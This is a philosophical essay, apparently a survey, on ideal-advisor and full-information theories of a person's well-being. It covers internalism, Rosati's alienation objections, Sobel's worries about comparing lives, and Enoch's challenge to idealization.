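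Hawkins denies that any such constraint applies to possible goods. Consider Miserable Martha, an artist with recurrent bouts of depression that improve her work. A medication would end the depressions and slightly change her personality. She would be less creative, but she could have healthy relationships and succeed at other things she found equally gratifying. Suppose this would be the best continuation of her life. Even when she is well and knows exactly what that life would contain, Martha may feel no inclination to take the medication. Hawkins thinks taking it can still be the best choice for her, because a theory has to guarantee only that she would respond positively to the goods once she had them.

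If Hawkins is right, much of what looked like a failure to engage is not a problem for advisor theories. The uneducated labourer's indifference to theorems is no objection to an advisor who wants him to study mathematics, but it would be if he studied for ten years and still felt nothing. Hawkins thinks advisor theories are vulnerable to this kind of case, because someone might get what her informed self wants for her and find no value in it.

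### Reasons to accept any version

Dorsey remarks that nearly everyone finds resonance plausible, but that we have surprisingly little reason to believe in it. According to Hawkins, Dorsey thinks too many other intuitions conflict with resonance for intuition alone to support it, so he looks for a substantive argument. Hawkins thinks he exaggerates the conflict. In her experience, people are rarely both drawn to internalism about a person's good and moved by the supposed counterexamples to it.

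In *Internalism About a Person's Good* (2011), Alexander Sarch criticizes Rosati's and Velleman's arguments for internalism and rejects two-tier internalism itself. Hawkins calls his criticisms important but notes that he never considers a constraint like hers, which is restricted to goods a person already has, so his objection to Rosati's formulation does not apply to it. She admits that she offers no direct argument for internalism. As indirect support, she points out that theorists with very different starting points keep adjusting their views to respect something like it. Even Shelly Kagan, in exploring an objective account of well-being, found it unappealing to say that he could be extremely well off while utterly miserable.

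An opponent who rejects internalism altogether can ignore the alienation objection, but Railton, who accepts the requirement, can't.

### How an idealized advisor passes the test

Railton can point to the words "if he were rational and aware". On the strongest reading his theory allows, a rational and aware Ann is Ann-Plus, the counterpart of Lonnie-Plus. Suppose Ann-Plus wants Ann to stay in the religion that demeans her. The religion then has a connection with what Ann would find attractive if she were rational and aware, because Ann-Plus finds something attractive in Ann's staying. The same reasoning applies to anything else Ann-Plus might want for Ann, so on this reading no full-information account can fail the test, however strange its advice.

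The formulations differ in how far they allow this.

| Formulation | Whose response matters | Can idealizing the person satisfy it automatically? |
|---|---|---|
| Railton's sentence | The person, if rational and aware | Yes, if "aware" means fully informed |
| Simple internalism | The person, in any condition she is capable of reaching | Yes, if she could become her own advisor |
| Two-tier internalism | The ideal self and the actual person | In part: the actual person must also care about the ideal self's wishes |
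| Resonance constraint | The person who values the thing | Only if an attitude she would have under ideal conditions counts |
| Fanciullo's engagement constraint | The person who has the good | No |
| Hawkins's constraint | The person who has the good, at that time | No |

If "rational and aware" meant something more modest, such as being sober and knowing what is in the bottle, the constraint would have some content again, but a full-information account might then violate it. The wording alone doesn't settle which reading is right, as is also true of "could" in the statement of internalism.

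Two-tier internalism has more content because it gives the actual person a say, though a very general one. Ann can care about what her ideal self would want without having any idea what that is, much as one can trust a doctor before hearing the diagnosis. When she learns that her ideal self would want her to stay in the religion, she may conclude, like the prejudiced man in Shemmer's example, that her ideal self has gone mad. Her earlier deference would have met Rosati's requirement, even though she saw no merit in the advice itself.

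The constraints that apply once a person has the good are harder to satisfy, but an advisor can get around them by recommending that the person change first. Ann-Plus might want Ann to take a drug that would make her love pointless meetings. Ann would then feel real enthusiasm for her job, as both Fanciullo and Hawkins require. For Hawkins, whether the drug was a good choice would depend on how much good the rest of Ann's life then contained. Hawkins thinks Martha will quite likely be unmoved by the facts about her medication, particularly if she "can't personally identify with the individual she would become". Hawkins thinks this lack of identification explains why Martha isn't motivated, but gives it no weight in deciding what is good for her.

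## Why the advisor may be a stranger to the person advised

Connie Rosati gives a person's distance from her changed self far more weight than Hawkins does. She argues that a self who knows everything about a person's options may have become too unlike that person to decide what is good for her. This objection is awkward for supporters of full-information accounts because it appeals to a thought that attracts people to those accounts. In *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, Noggle describes the intuition behind desire-based theories as the idea that the ends by which we judge the success of a person's life must not be "completely alien" to her own.

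Rosati starts from the common hope that people could choose well if they knew, all at once, what each of their possible lives would hold and what it would be like to live it. They would then have a bird's-eye view that included the points of view of everyone they might become. In her first argument, Rosati supposes that someone could have such a view and considers what that person would care about. In her second, she denies that anyone could have it.

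### The person without empathy

Norlin's example is a tactless person without empathy, whom we can call Nora. We can suppose she is deciding whether to keep pointing out her friends' faults.

Rosati's first premise is that Nora's good must connect with what Nora cares about. The second is that, on a full-information account, Nora's advisor must comprehend her options imaginatively as well as intellectually to count as informed. Nora can say how uncomfortable the friends feel, since they have often told her, but her advisor must also grasp what the discomfort is like, which takes empathy.

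Rosati then claims that this capacity changes what the advisor cares about. Someone who winces along with the friends will ordinarily want the remarks to stop, whereas Nora doesn't mind them. She doesn't share her advisor's concern for the friends, and she may not care what a person with that concern wants for her. If so, the advisor's wishes connect with nothing she cares about and therefore can't determine her good.

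One response is to deny that the advisor needs empathy. According to Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of the debate posted on LessWrong, Anton Tupa took this line in a 2006 doctoral thesis. Tupa had trouble seeing how knowing what an experience is like is "evaluative in any important sense". He argued that an advisor could assess a life from propositional knowledge, the kind we can put into sentences, without adopting the point of view of the person living it. Nora's advisor could then know that the friends wince, complain and stop calling, and still be as unfeeling as Nora. But theorists required imagination because the person who has never tasted pineapple could read a whole book about it and still not want any.

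A defender of the full-information account might also doubt that feeling what others feel brings concern for them. A skilled bully may imagine a victim's humiliation perfectly and enjoy the thought. This doubt doesn't rescue the account, which has to give the right answer for everyone, including people whose concerns would change.

Norlin's comparison with the chocolate-hater is a little unfair to Railton. An advisor who knows that someone hates chocolate, and who is considering what to want in her place, would hardly order her a chocolate pie. Nora's advisor likewise knows that Nora feels nothing when her friends wince. What the advisor would want for her is less obvious than the comparison suggests, and there are at least three possibilities:

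- The advisor wants Nora to hold her tongue because she will otherwise end up eating alone, and Nora likes company. This advice engages her.
- The advisor wants her to hold her tongue for her friends' sake. This may leave her cold, but it also looks like a wish for the friends' good and not for hers.
- The advisor wants her to become empathetic, because a friendship in which people feel for each other is better to have than mere company at dinner. This wish does concern Nora's own good, and she may not see why anyone would have it.

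Only the wish that Nora become empathetic supports Rosati's argument. It is also the kind of advice people wanted a fully informed advisor to give, since Nora could have worked out for herself that being rude leaves people eating alone.

In that case, Rosati's argument supports the claim that a person may not recognize the value of what she is advised to do more strongly than the claim that the advice won't move her. If nobody can grasp the friends' discomfort without empathy, Nora presumably can't grasp the value of sharing their feelings either. Whether the advice also fails to move her depends on how much she trusts people who understand more than she does.

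### What Nora is capable of knowing

Norlin explains the appeal of full-information accounts by comparing them with a standard account of colour. A thing is yellow if it would look yellow to a certain kind of person under certain conditions. Similarly, we might say that something is good for Nora if it would look good to her when she was well informed. This leaves open how well informed she has to be. On the limited reading that Norlin suggests, the advisor knows only what Nora is capable of knowing, and so needs no empathy and has no reason to diverge from her. Rosati's own constraint comes close to this, since it refers to someone who is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information.

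But "capable" is as ambiguous here as "could" was in the statement of internalism. With five years of patient therapy, Nora might learn to feel what her friends feel. If that counts as being capable of it, her advisor is again the empathetic one. If it doesn't, her advisor knows that people stop calling but can't fully grasp why, and may just want her to find tougher friends. Norlin's reply thus gives Nora an advisor who is no longer a stranger to her, but who may not see what is missing from her life.

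Norlin thinks that all these views are fairly similar, and that people exaggerate the difference between full and limited information because they confuse it with the difference between absolutism and relativism about the good. They associate limited information with a personal viewpoint, and full information with a perspective from which things look the same to everyone. Yet two advisors could know exactly the same things and still want different careers for the two people they advise. Norlin is right to separate the two distinctions. But he also suggests that once a theorist has accepted relativism, the choice between full and limited information is mostly a matter of working out the details. In Nora's case, that choice may determine whether she would be better off if she changed.

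### Counting her ideals

Rosati also argues that a full-information account can't properly deal with the question of what kind of person to be, because it identifies a person with her current motivational system, roughly everything that now moves her to act. Yet someone can hold ideals that conflict with that system. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that personal ideals are part of the system.

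Suppose Nora admires an aunt who always noticed when somebody was hurt, and wishes she were more like her, though her behaviour doesn't show it. On Beaulieu's proposal, this wish counts as one of her present motives, so her advisor's hope that she will become empathetic connects with something she already cares about, even if she can't yet fully understand what she admires. If she did change, she would have some grounds for saying that she had developed a value of her own. The proposal therefore helps with failures of ownership as well as failures to engage.

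Counting a person's ideals among her motives helps only if she has the right ideals. A different Nora might pride herself on being the one friend who tells the truth. Counting this pride puts her further from her advisor than before, because the advisor now opposes an ideal she holds and not just a bad habit. Rosati needs only one such person for her argument.

Beaulieu also argues that becoming fully informed changes a person for the better. That is easy to accept for the man with the bottle, who is better off by his own standards once he knows about the petrol. But empathy would improve the truth-telling Nora by her advisor's standards, and Rosati disputes that those standards have any authority over her. Beaulieu's argument would be stronger for a change that the person could welcome in advance, as the Nora who admires her aunt could.

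### The same facts, pictured differently

So far, each person has had only one advisor. Velleman gave a reason to doubt this in his 1988 criticism of Brandt. As Velleman reports, Brandt limits the information used in cognitive psychotherapy to what the science of the person's day accepts, what publicly accessible evidence supports, and the principles of logic. (Loeb thought that a restriction to the science of the day would make a person's good implausibly relative, since a new issue of a medical journal might change what was good for somebody.) But Brandt says much less about how the person should represent this information, beyond requiring her to do so repeatedly and vividly.

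Velleman objects that the same facts move us differently depending on how we represent them. The Harvard professor with an offer from Los Angeles, for example, can think about the drive to work in two ways. He can picture one evening in a line of cars, with the sun in his eyes and something good on the radio, or he can look at a chart of the hours he will spend in traffic over ten years. Both are accurate, and he can go over either one repeatedly, as Brandt's procedure requires. If the picture mildly irritates him and the chart horrifies him, he may want to accept the offer after going over the picture and refuse it after going over the chart. In that case, being fully and vividly informed does not determine which he would want.

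Brandt's defenders could tell him to use every representation, but the effect might depend on the order in which he used them, and a gripping image can outweigh a chart. They could instead choose the representation that gives each fact its proper weight, but that would require knowing how much the traffic ought to matter to him, which the procedure was meant to reveal. Relying on the way he naturally pictures things doesn't help either. A man who is terrified of flying naturally pictures the crash, and his fear is the sort of thing that cognitive psychotherapy should correct.

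A more promising reply is to accept that there are several advisors. A commenter on Gwern's summary, torekp, argues that a theory of well-being should not be more definite than its subject. A good definition of baldness will not call one man bald and his neighbour not bald because of a few hairs. Similarly, if some of a person's well-informed selves recommend one life and others recommend another, we can conclude that the two lives are incomparable. This seems right for close calls. But if a sufficiently well-made film could make almost any life attractive, most of the choices that people agonize over would be between incomparable options, and the theory would give no answer where they most wanted one.

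The professor can understand both of his informed desires, and either might move him. But if his advisor's view of Los Angeles depends on whether the advisor was shown a picture or a chart, it is hard to regard that view as a development of the professor's own values.

### Better off dead

An advisor can also have trouble appreciating the life of the person advised. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the full-information approach is unworkable, and one of his worries is that the advisor might judge the actual person better off dead. Muehlhauser and Williamson explain this worry by comparing the actual person to someone left with severe mental damage by an accident. If you considered now whether such a life would be worth living, you might think it wouldn't, mainly because it would be so much harder than the life you have. You might be judging it by how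 much you would lose rather than by how good or bad it would be to live. The advisor has had unlimited knowledge and powers of thought, so he may see any ordinary human life the way you see life after the accident.

Muehlhauser and Williamson add that death may sometimes really be of value to a person, so a theory is not absurd merely because an advisor could recommend it. Sobel's concern is that the advisor may recommend it out of bias. Muehlhauser and Williamson sketch a procedure in which many simulated versions of a person vote on what she values, but they admit that Sobel's concern plausibly still applies, since the versions may all have grown used to a richer existence.

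Sobel also argues more generally, in a passage Murphy quotes, that the limitations a full-information account removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" as we do. A crossword is fun because the answers don't come at once, and someone who saw them all immediately would have no reason to do it. Murphy likens this to Michael Sandel's complaint that the chooser in Rawls's imaginary contract is too abstract, cut off from the particular circumstances that make it possible to decide anything. Unlike Nora's advisor, who valued something Nora couldn't appreciate, this advisor may have lost the ability to appreciate what the person advised values.

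Gwern dismisses the worry that an ideal judge would despise us and wish us dead as obvious anthropomorphism, since an ideal judge need not share our tendency to despair at a comparison. That would be a good answer if any wise being could serve as the judge. But on a full-information account, the advisor's wishes are supposed to matter because the advisor is a version of the person. If we remove every human reaction that might distort the advisor's judgement, we avoid the contempt but make it harder to explain why the advisor counts as a version of that person.

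The most natural repair is to stipulate that the advisor is benevolent and wants the actual person to do well. Shemmer objected that this makes the definition of well-being circular. The circularity matters less to someone who only wants to find out what is good for people. Even then, benevolence may not solve Sobel's problem. People have a suffering animal put down because they care about it. If the advisor believes that an ordinary human life is not worth living, caring about the person will strengthen his wish for her death.

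A defender can drop the word "benevolent" and appeal to the advisor's concern for himself. On Railton's account, A+ considers what he would want if he were about to take A's place, so he has his own reasons to want A's life to go well. This avoids the circularity, but it also puts the advisor in the position of someone who knows the accident is about to happen to him and might well prefer not to survive it.

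It would help more to require the advisor to judge the life by how it feels to the person living it, without comparing it to his own. If she wakes up pleased to see the day, that would count in the life's favour, however dull it might seem to him. But her responses would then determine much of what the theory meant his wishes to determine. Some of the advisor's comparisons are also useful, because the Nora who has never known a close friendship may be pleased enough with her days without one.

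If a person enjoys her life, advice to end it plainly fails to engage her. This need not be a failure of recognition, since the accident example lets an ordinary person imagine how someone could see a life this way. The case for calling it a failure of ownership is stronger, because the advisor judges her life against experiences she has never had, and that standard need not have developed from anything she values.

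### How closely the advisor is tied to her

Tubert thinks the advisor is much less independent than this suggests. She argues against Philip Pettit and Michael Smith's proposal about internal reasons, which are reasons suitably related to a person's own motives. They propose that a person has an internal reason to do something only if her fully rational self wants her to do it and she can recognize and respond to that fact. They hold that a reason meeting only the first condition is external. Such a reason would be a clear case of alienated advice, because it would apply to a person who could not respond to it.

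Tubert replies that the advisor model is "too caught up" in the actual person's psychology to yield anything but internal reasons. An advisor who takes account of what a person can and can't do, as the squash player's advisor does, will not want her to do something she can't.

This partly answers Rosati, but a person may be able to act on advice without being able to see the point of it. Nora can keep quiet at dinner but lacks the capacity to respond to her friends' discomfort, so an advisor could respect every limit on what she can do and still have a motive that means nothing to her. Tubert therefore needs her other rule, that the advisor must hold the person's unmotivated desires fixed. If Jane enjoys Russian novels, that may give her a reason to read *War and Peace* over the summer, while Mike, who doesn't enjoy novels, may have no such reason. Likewise, Nora's advisor would have to work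 from Nora's liking for company and could not add a sympathy she doesn't have.

The same rule offers some protection against Sobel's advisor. Many people want to go on living for its own sake. Tubert's advisor would have to treat this desire as part of the circumstances and could not discard it on the ground that human lives are rather limited.

Tubert's claim is about reasons for action, though, and is less convincing as a claim about a person's good. Mike might come to love novels if he spent a winter reading them. His advisor could want him to try if he already had a desire that reading would serve, such as wanting more to talk about with Jane. Without such a desire, Tubert's rule gives the advisor no grounds for recommending *War and Peace*, even if it would be the great pleasure of Mike's life.

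## Whether one mind could compare every life open to a person

Before Mike's advisor can want him to spend a winter reading Russian novels, the advisor has to know what the winter would be like for Mike with and without them. So far, philosophers have stipulated that advisors know such things. In his 1994 article, Sobel asks how anyone could come to know them for every life open to a person.

His argument needs two claims, which Muehlhauser and Williamson state separately. A person can evaluate some lives only by experiencing them, and experiencing one life can leave her unable to experience another without bias. The first claim extends Shemmer's point about films to whole lives. Sobel later illustrated the second with first kisses. A person has many possible first kisses, with different people and at different ages, but she can learn what a kiss would be like as her first for only one of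 them, because afterward she has already kissed somebody.

If both claims are true, an advisor must live the lives to judge them, but living some of them makes her a worse judge of the others. Sobel looks for a way to inform her that avoids this problem.

### Reading about a life

The simplest way to let an advisor compare lives is to give her reports of them. Nora, who is tactless, might stay as she is or become sympathetic. Before forming a preference, her advisor reads an accurate description of each life, which can be as long as we like. This advisor remains recognizably Nora, because a person can read a great deal about sympathy without becoming sympathetic.

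For the same reason, she is in the position of someone who has only read about pineapple. She can read that the sympathetic Nora was glad to have kept quiet, but she can't tell how much that gladness is worth. (L. A. Paul later built an account of choice around experiences that nobody can know in advance.)

A commenter on Gwern's *Against utilitarianism* suspects that Sobel's argument commits the same fallacy as the thought experiment about Mary the colour scientist. Mary knows every physical fact about red but has never seen it, and philosophers disagree about whether she would learn a new fact when she saw it. Sobel's argument doesn't seem to depend on the answer. In *Phenomenal Well-Being*, Campbell (2006) describes an advisor who learns by experience, and is willing to suppose that the advisor gains only physical information represented in a special way. If a written report can't represent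 the information that way, its reader still lacks something. But anyone who agrees with Tupa that propositional knowledge is enough can accept an advisor who only reads reports.

### Living the lives in series

Alternatively, the advisor lives each life herself and remembers the earlier ones, which should give her first-hand knowledge of them all. But only her first life feels to her as it would to the person she advises. Campbell gives the example of a person whose possible lives all include 1963. News of Kennedy's assassination has its genuine effect on the advisor only in the first life, because she already knows about it in the later ones.

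This is a bigger problem for Nora's tactless life than for a piece of news. Suppose her advisor comes to it after a life of sympathy. *Against utilitarianism* distinguishes two versions of the serial model, one in which the advisor lives the same life as the person would and one in which she lives a different life. If the advisor remembers how much tactless remarks hurt, she may hold her tongue, and then she isn't living the tactless life. If she makes the remarks anyway, knowing what they do to people, she finds out what it is like to be cruel rather than blunt, and so doesn't learn what she needed to.

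If the advisor experiences the tactless life first, earlier lives can't influence her reaction to it, but it can then influence her reaction to whichever life comes second. Loeb adds that repetition can itself change an advisor's reactions, for example by making her bored, bitter or indifferent.

### Forgetting each life before the next

In the model that Sobel presents as the most plausible, the advisor gets amnesia after each life. She enters the next one with no memory of the others or of being an advisor, so each first kiss feels like her first and Kennedy's death shocks her every time. At the end, she gets all her memories back. Campbell compares this to a dream that seems real while it lasts, but that the dreamer vividly recalls on waking and can tell apart from the rest of her experience.

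The advisor lived each life with its own outlook, but when she wakes she recalls them all from a single outlook, formed by all the memories together. Suddenly recalling a life from that outlook may be very unlike living it. Suppose she remembers an evening when the tactless Nora told a friend that his poems were bad and went home pleased with her own honesty. She also remembers being a woman who would have known that he cried. She can recall being pleased, but she may no longer be able to judge what the pleasure was worth to someone who never found out about his tears.

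Sobel also suggests that the process might drive the advisor insane. We could stipulate that she stays sane, but Muehlhauser and Williamson reply that perhaps anyone similar enough to the original person to set the standard for her good would go mad. If so, the stipulation would rule out every suitable advisor. Gwern again objects that this is anthropomorphism, but a mind hardy enough to survive thousands of lifetimes would be less like Nora's. The worry about recall seems more damaging, since it doesn't depend on a guess about how much a mind can endure.

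### Advisors of different ages

Even if the recall works, we have to decide when in a person's life to start. Campbell imagines Susan, who is fifty. We could give full information to her as she was at five, as she was at twenty or as she is now. If only someone at the end of her life has enough experience to judge, we would have to consult an enormous number of possible old Susans, because she has many years left and many ways to spend them. Sobel calls this the problem of too many voices.

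Advisors with the same information may still disagree, because they are different people. If Susan wanted adventure at twenty and wants a quiet garden at fifty, her advisor from each age can know exactly how the other feels without feeling that way herself. Muehlhauser and Williamson think the two are unlikely to share a perspective, and say that anyone who claims they would needs to argue for it. Picking one age looks arbitrary, and combining the advisors' views requires some way to weigh what matters at twenty against what matters at fifty. Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) cites Allan Gibbard's defence of a nineteenth-century view, which Sidgwick shared, that comparing utility within one person is as much of a problem as comparing it between people.

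A defender could say that the information would outweigh these differences. After ten thousand lives, it might hardly matter whether the advisor began at twenty or at fifty. The two versions of her would then agree, but by the same reasoning it would hardly matter that she began as Susan.

### An advisor with no character left

Rosati's second argument concerns this loss of character. Norlin explains it by contrasting a choice between lives with a choice between licorice and peach ice cream. Someone's tastes stay the same whichever ice cream she eats, so she can judge both flavors by the same tastes. But Nora is deciding whether to cultivate certain sensibilities or suppress them. A normal person must already be a certain sort of person to fully appreciate a life of sympathetic attention to others, and the same is true of a life of resolute obtuseness. An advisor who could fully appreciate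 both would be "so chameleon-like as to have no independent personality" from which to prefer one to the other.

The earlier complaint was that Nora's advisor might be a stranger to her. Rosati's chameleon raises a worse problem because, unlike a stranger, it may have no preferences, or none that come from any particular source.

Full-information accounts therefore face a dilemma. An advisor who keeps Nora's character, or any other settled character, can't fully appreciate some lives, so her information is incomplete. If we complete her information, she loses the character that would have given her a reason to prefer one life and made that preference Nora's.

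Campbell considers an advisor who is too obtuse to appreciate other people's viewpoints and is just as obtuse each time he wakes from a life. Campbell answers that living from so many perspectives would necessarily make the advisor less obtuse. That may be true, but it accepts that the advisor loses his character. If obtuseness was part of what made him a version of the person he advises, then gaining the information this way means he is no longer a version of that person.

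We could try giving the advisor a new character once she has all the information. But in a passage Campbell quotes, Velleman argues that nobody is capable of knowing everything, so making someone know everything would take significant changes to her psychology, and many different changes "would do the trick". Different changes could produce different wishes. If we choose the character whose wishes look sensible to us, we are giving the advice ourselves.

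### Comparing lives a pair at a time

Shemmer accepts a version of the objection on which comparing lives means occupying conflicting points of view at the same time. Campbell questions whether an advisor has to occupy them at the same time. Suppose an advisor must compare a person's possible lives as a sadist and as a philanthropist. Campbell concedes that nobody could fully appreciate the delight of causing suffering and the delight of relieving it at the same moment. But nobody can fully appreciate the tastes of chocolate and strawberry at the same moment either, and people compare those without difficulty.

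His own advisor experiences the lives as often as she likes, with amnesia between them, and then compares them in pairs. She judges which life was more satisfying, meaning which felt better on the whole from the inside. The more satisfying life gets two points, or each gets one if she can't tell which was more satisfying. The points are useful because she might be unable to separate X from Y, or Y from Z, and still be sure that X was more satisfying than Z. In that case X scores three, Y two and Z one.

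Campbell expects every competent judge to reach much the same ranking, because the satisfaction is already part of each experience. He thinks even a lab rat might manage the comparisons by pressing levers. If he is right, it doesn't matter whether we start with Susan at twenty or at fifty, and the advisor needs no character beyond the ability to tell which experience felt better.

This is a good answer to a narrower question than Railton's. Campbell ranks lives by how they feel, and he points out that an advisor might not want the top-ranked life for the person she advises if, for example, it were the life of a serial killer. He also allows that the demand for a context of choice has more force against theories on which the advisor's reactions determine value. Someone who replied that satisfaction is all there is to a person's good would be defending hedonism, which doesn't need an advisor.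 Campbell recognizes this when he says that the ranking could exist without one.

A less ambitious reply is that partial acquaintance is often enough. Another commenter on *Against utilitarianism* imagines two people who live for a single day. Alice spends it reading a good book, and Bob spends it being beaten up by angry baboons. The commenter has lived neither day but has no trouble judging Alice's life better. The response is that this is like claiming to have a method that can tell whether any given program will ever stop (a solution to the halting problem) because you can see that one very short program stops. The commenter's side answers that "you can't judge lives" is an odd way of saying that there is at least one pair of lives you can't judge.

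Both sides have a point. Most people choosing between jobs don't have to imagine becoming a sadist, and a rough idea of each job may be enough for them. But Nora is choosing which of two characters to have, and a rough idea of sympathy may not be enough for that choice.

### When the advisor can't exist

Gwern's broader reply is that an advisor need not be infallible, since no moral agent could be. For example, someone who respects the right to live might make the wrong decision about whether to reboot a computer that claims to be conscious and objects. If we tolerate mistakes, we can accept an advisor who has only read reports, or who remembers her lives imperfectly.

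How much this helps depends on what the advisor is for. If her wishes define Nora's good, there is no further truth about Nora's good for her to miss. She can still be wrong about what the lives are like, but that weakens the reason for consulting her. Sobel thinks the best rationale for idealizing a person is that it promises what Sidgwick called a "perfect forecast" of her options, and that an idealization loses this rationale to the extent that it can't deliver one. (He nevertheless regards informed-desire accounts as the most plausible theories of well-being on offer.)

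A definition also needs the advisor to be possible. If no version of Nora could fully appreciate both lives, it is unclear what could make it true that such a version would want one of them. On one standard treatment of conditionals, every claim about what that version would want would be true, so everything would count as good for Nora.

Norlin says Rosati has shown only that trying to imagine such an advisor leads to vexing problems, not that one is impossible. Beaulieu argues that one mind with enough memory could appreciate differing viewpoints. Gwern adds that the laws of psychology are just one of many possibilities that physics allows, so a mind that breaks them is still possible. These replies make it more believable that *something* could compare all the lives. A full-information account also needs that something to still be Nora in a sense that matters to her, and the replies do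 less to show this.

A procedure used as a source of evidence doesn't need a single advisor who can compare every life. In Muehlhauser and Williamson's voting procedure, a kind of parliament, each extrapolated self knows only part of what that advisor had to know. They admit that members who haven't experienced the other lives may misjudge features of their own, but a procedure with this flaw can still be used if its results are good enough.

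A comment below their post compares the task to programming a computer to play chess. Nobody can compute perfect play, but a program can approximate it because the rules define what counts as winning. If the idea of Nora's ideal advisor is incoherent, no procedure can approximate what that advisor would say, and her case has no equivalent of the rules of chess. The extrapolated selves can still report on their own lives. One might tell the tactless Nora that she will be lonely at sixty, and another that sympathy is exhausting. She could learn a good deal from both, but she would still have to decide whose standards to use in weighing the loneliness against the exhaustion.

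## Why idealize at all, and how far

If a person's actual desires settled what was good for her, nobody would need an advisor who can compare whole lives. The petrol and pineapple cases are the usual reasons for thinking they don't. Both suggest informing people before consulting their wishes, but neither explains why information should give a wish authority, or how much information is enough.

Loeb finds two intuitions behind full-information theories, and together they make it hard to know how far to idealize. The motivational intuition is that a person's good must be able to move her, and the epistemological one is that she judges better when she knows more. The man with the bottle can satisfy both, because he changes his mind as soon as he learns about the petrol. For the labourer, though, each lesson in mathematics gives his advisor a better idea of a mathematician's life but makes the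 labourer less likely to be moved by what the advisor wants. Loeb thinks that seeing the two intuitions clearly shows why we should reject full-information theories.

The philosopher David Enoch argues that subjectivists, who hold that desires make things good for people, have no reason to add any knowledge at all when they idealize. A theorist who hopes to compromise by adding knowledge only until motivation begins to suffer would still need such a reason.

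### A watch that makes the time

One obvious reason to idealize is that otherwise people could never be wrong. The blog post *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) makes this point against a naive relativism on which an act is wrong for you if and only if you disapprove of it. Merely holding a moral attitude would make it right for you, so you could never improve your moral views, and reflecting on them would be a waste of time. Something similar is true of a person's good. If wanting to drink from the bottle made the drink good for the man, he would have no reason to sniff it first.

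Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) turns this reasoning against subjectivists. Sobel sets out the argument in detail before replying to it. Enoch compares idealizing to looking after a watch. We charge the battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a watch in good order is more likely to show it correctly. If the time did depend on the watch, then when a watch with a dying battery showed ten past four, it would *be* ten past four, and we would have no such reason to charge the battery.

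According to Enoch, subjectivists think desires determine what is good, as if a watch determined the time instead of tracking it. If they prefer informed desires because informed people are more likely to be right about what is good, they assume, like their opponents, that some things are good independently of desires. If they don't idealize desires at all, they have to accept that drinking petrol is good for a man who wants to drink it because he thinks it is gin.

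Subjectivists could instead say only that idealized theories give the right verdicts. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument, but replies that many possible theories would give the same verdicts, so a theory needs more in its favour. Arthur Ripstein similarly objects that there are many ways to idealize a person, and that choosing between them requires judging their results by an independent standard. Subjectivists could also point out, as David Lewis did, that people who are unsure whether something would be good for them ordinarily try to imagine it more fully. Enoch answers that they do so because they believe, perhaps wrongly, that imagining it helps them detect a value that is already there.

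Enoch concedes that his arguments leave subjectivists one way out. They can say that ordinary thinking about value is confused, and offer a revised version that keeps as much of it as they can defend. This is a big concession, because Sobel counts Lewis, Brandt, Williams and Railton among those who offered their theories in this spirit.

PhilArchive's *Citations of Why Idealize?* lists many other replies, with abstracts. In one of them, Marko Jurjako (2017) argues that at least some theories that tie reasons to our responses can justify idealizing, and he draws an analogy with colour, as Norlin did. Someone who thinks a lemon is yellow because it looks yellow can still refuse to judge its colour by candlelight. This shows that a property can depend on our responses without depending on all of them, but it gives less support to Railton's A+. Daylight is an ordinary condition for looking at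 lemons, whereas A+ is fully informed, and people ordinarily want things while awake and sober but ignorant of a good deal.

### What the desire is for

Sobel's own reason for idealizing doesn't depend on a prior fact about what is good for anyone. Suppose testers want to find out which flavour of ice cream a woman likes best. They might cleanse her palate between tastes, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order so that traces of toothpaste don't always spoil the same flavour. They can also work double-blind, so that nobody can steer the result. These precautions help her respond to what each flavour is like for her. The testers have to believe that there is a fact about that, but not that she has a favourite flavour independently of what she likes.

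In the same way, there are non-evaluative facts about what each option in a person's life would be like. A woman who wants an option because she has a false picture of it wants the option as she imagines it. Sobel allows that we can still say she desires it, but her desire doesn't respond to what the option is really like. He thinks this is what people mean when they say afterwards that they didn't "really want" something. Informed desires are, in his phrase, "more genuinely for their object", and if wanting a thing makes it good for her, it seems reasonable to require that she want the thing itself.

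Sobel also doubts that anyone chose full information to rig the results, since critics complain that nobody can tell what a fully informed person would want. (Matthew Kieran made a similar complaint about art in 2008. People's character and autobiography affect how they appreciate a work, so they are unlikely to know how their ideal counterparts would respond to it.) Sobel's argument is only half convincing, because a theorist may have no idea what A+ would say about most things and still have invented him to give the right answer in the petrol case.

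Sobel's account easily handles the petrol case, because the man's desire for what is in the bottle depends on a false belief about it. But Sobel recognizes that the man is mistaken only about a means. Someone could accept all this and still deny that information should change what a person wants for its own sake. Even the woman in the ice cream case might only have found a means to an end, if she had been looking all along for a flavour she would enjoy.

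A change of ultimate aims is a better test. A man might want to live alone in a lighthouse for its own sake because he pictures the solitude as peaceful. If he knew how bored and lonely he would really be there, he would no longer want it. Sobel's explanation works here too, because the man wanted a peaceful solitude that the lighthouse doesn't offer. Information has corrected something other than a belief about means, yet it is hard to see anything alien in the result.

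The explanation is less successful when information creates an aim. The labourer's informed self loves proofs for their own sake, and his desire for them is as accurate as a desire can be. But the labourer had no desire for proofs, so he had no mistaken desire for the information to correct. Sobel would probably compare him to someone who has never tried butter pecan ice cream but would like it. Sobel thinks the fact that this person would like the flavour already connects him to it, in a way that explains why it suits him. That seems right for ice cream, because he can try it with the tastes he already has. But the labourer's informed self has acquired different tastes, so knowing that his desire fits its object doesn't tell us whether it also fits the labourer.

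A person can also understand accurately what he desires without desiring it because of that understanding. Shemmer's religious convert may have understood the faith equally well before and after his conversion. Sobel can partly deal with this, since he requires that accurate information create or sustain the desire, and here it may have done neither. But if two equally well-informed versions of the man respond to the same facts with opposite desires, both desires meet the requirement.

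Some subjectivists follow Hume in holding that reason sets no standards for what to want, but they also tend to dismiss misinformed desires. Jay Jian argued in 2020 that these commitments are in tension, because dismissing a misinformed desire requires a principle about which desires are feasible, and such a principle already restricts, to some extent, what it is rational to want. If Jian is right, appeals to information depend more on other standards than Sobel's account suggests.

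Sobel mentions another possible rationale, that the purpose of reason is to discover what is true, so people who form their desires knowing all the facts are more rational. Lillehammer objects that this kind of argument already relies on a normative notion that a theory with modest metaphysical commitments ought to explain. Sobel sets the rationale aside on historical grounds, because Williams required only that the person have no false beliefs and Lewis required only that her imagination be accurate. Anyone seeking the greatest possible rationality would presumably have required the person to know every truth.

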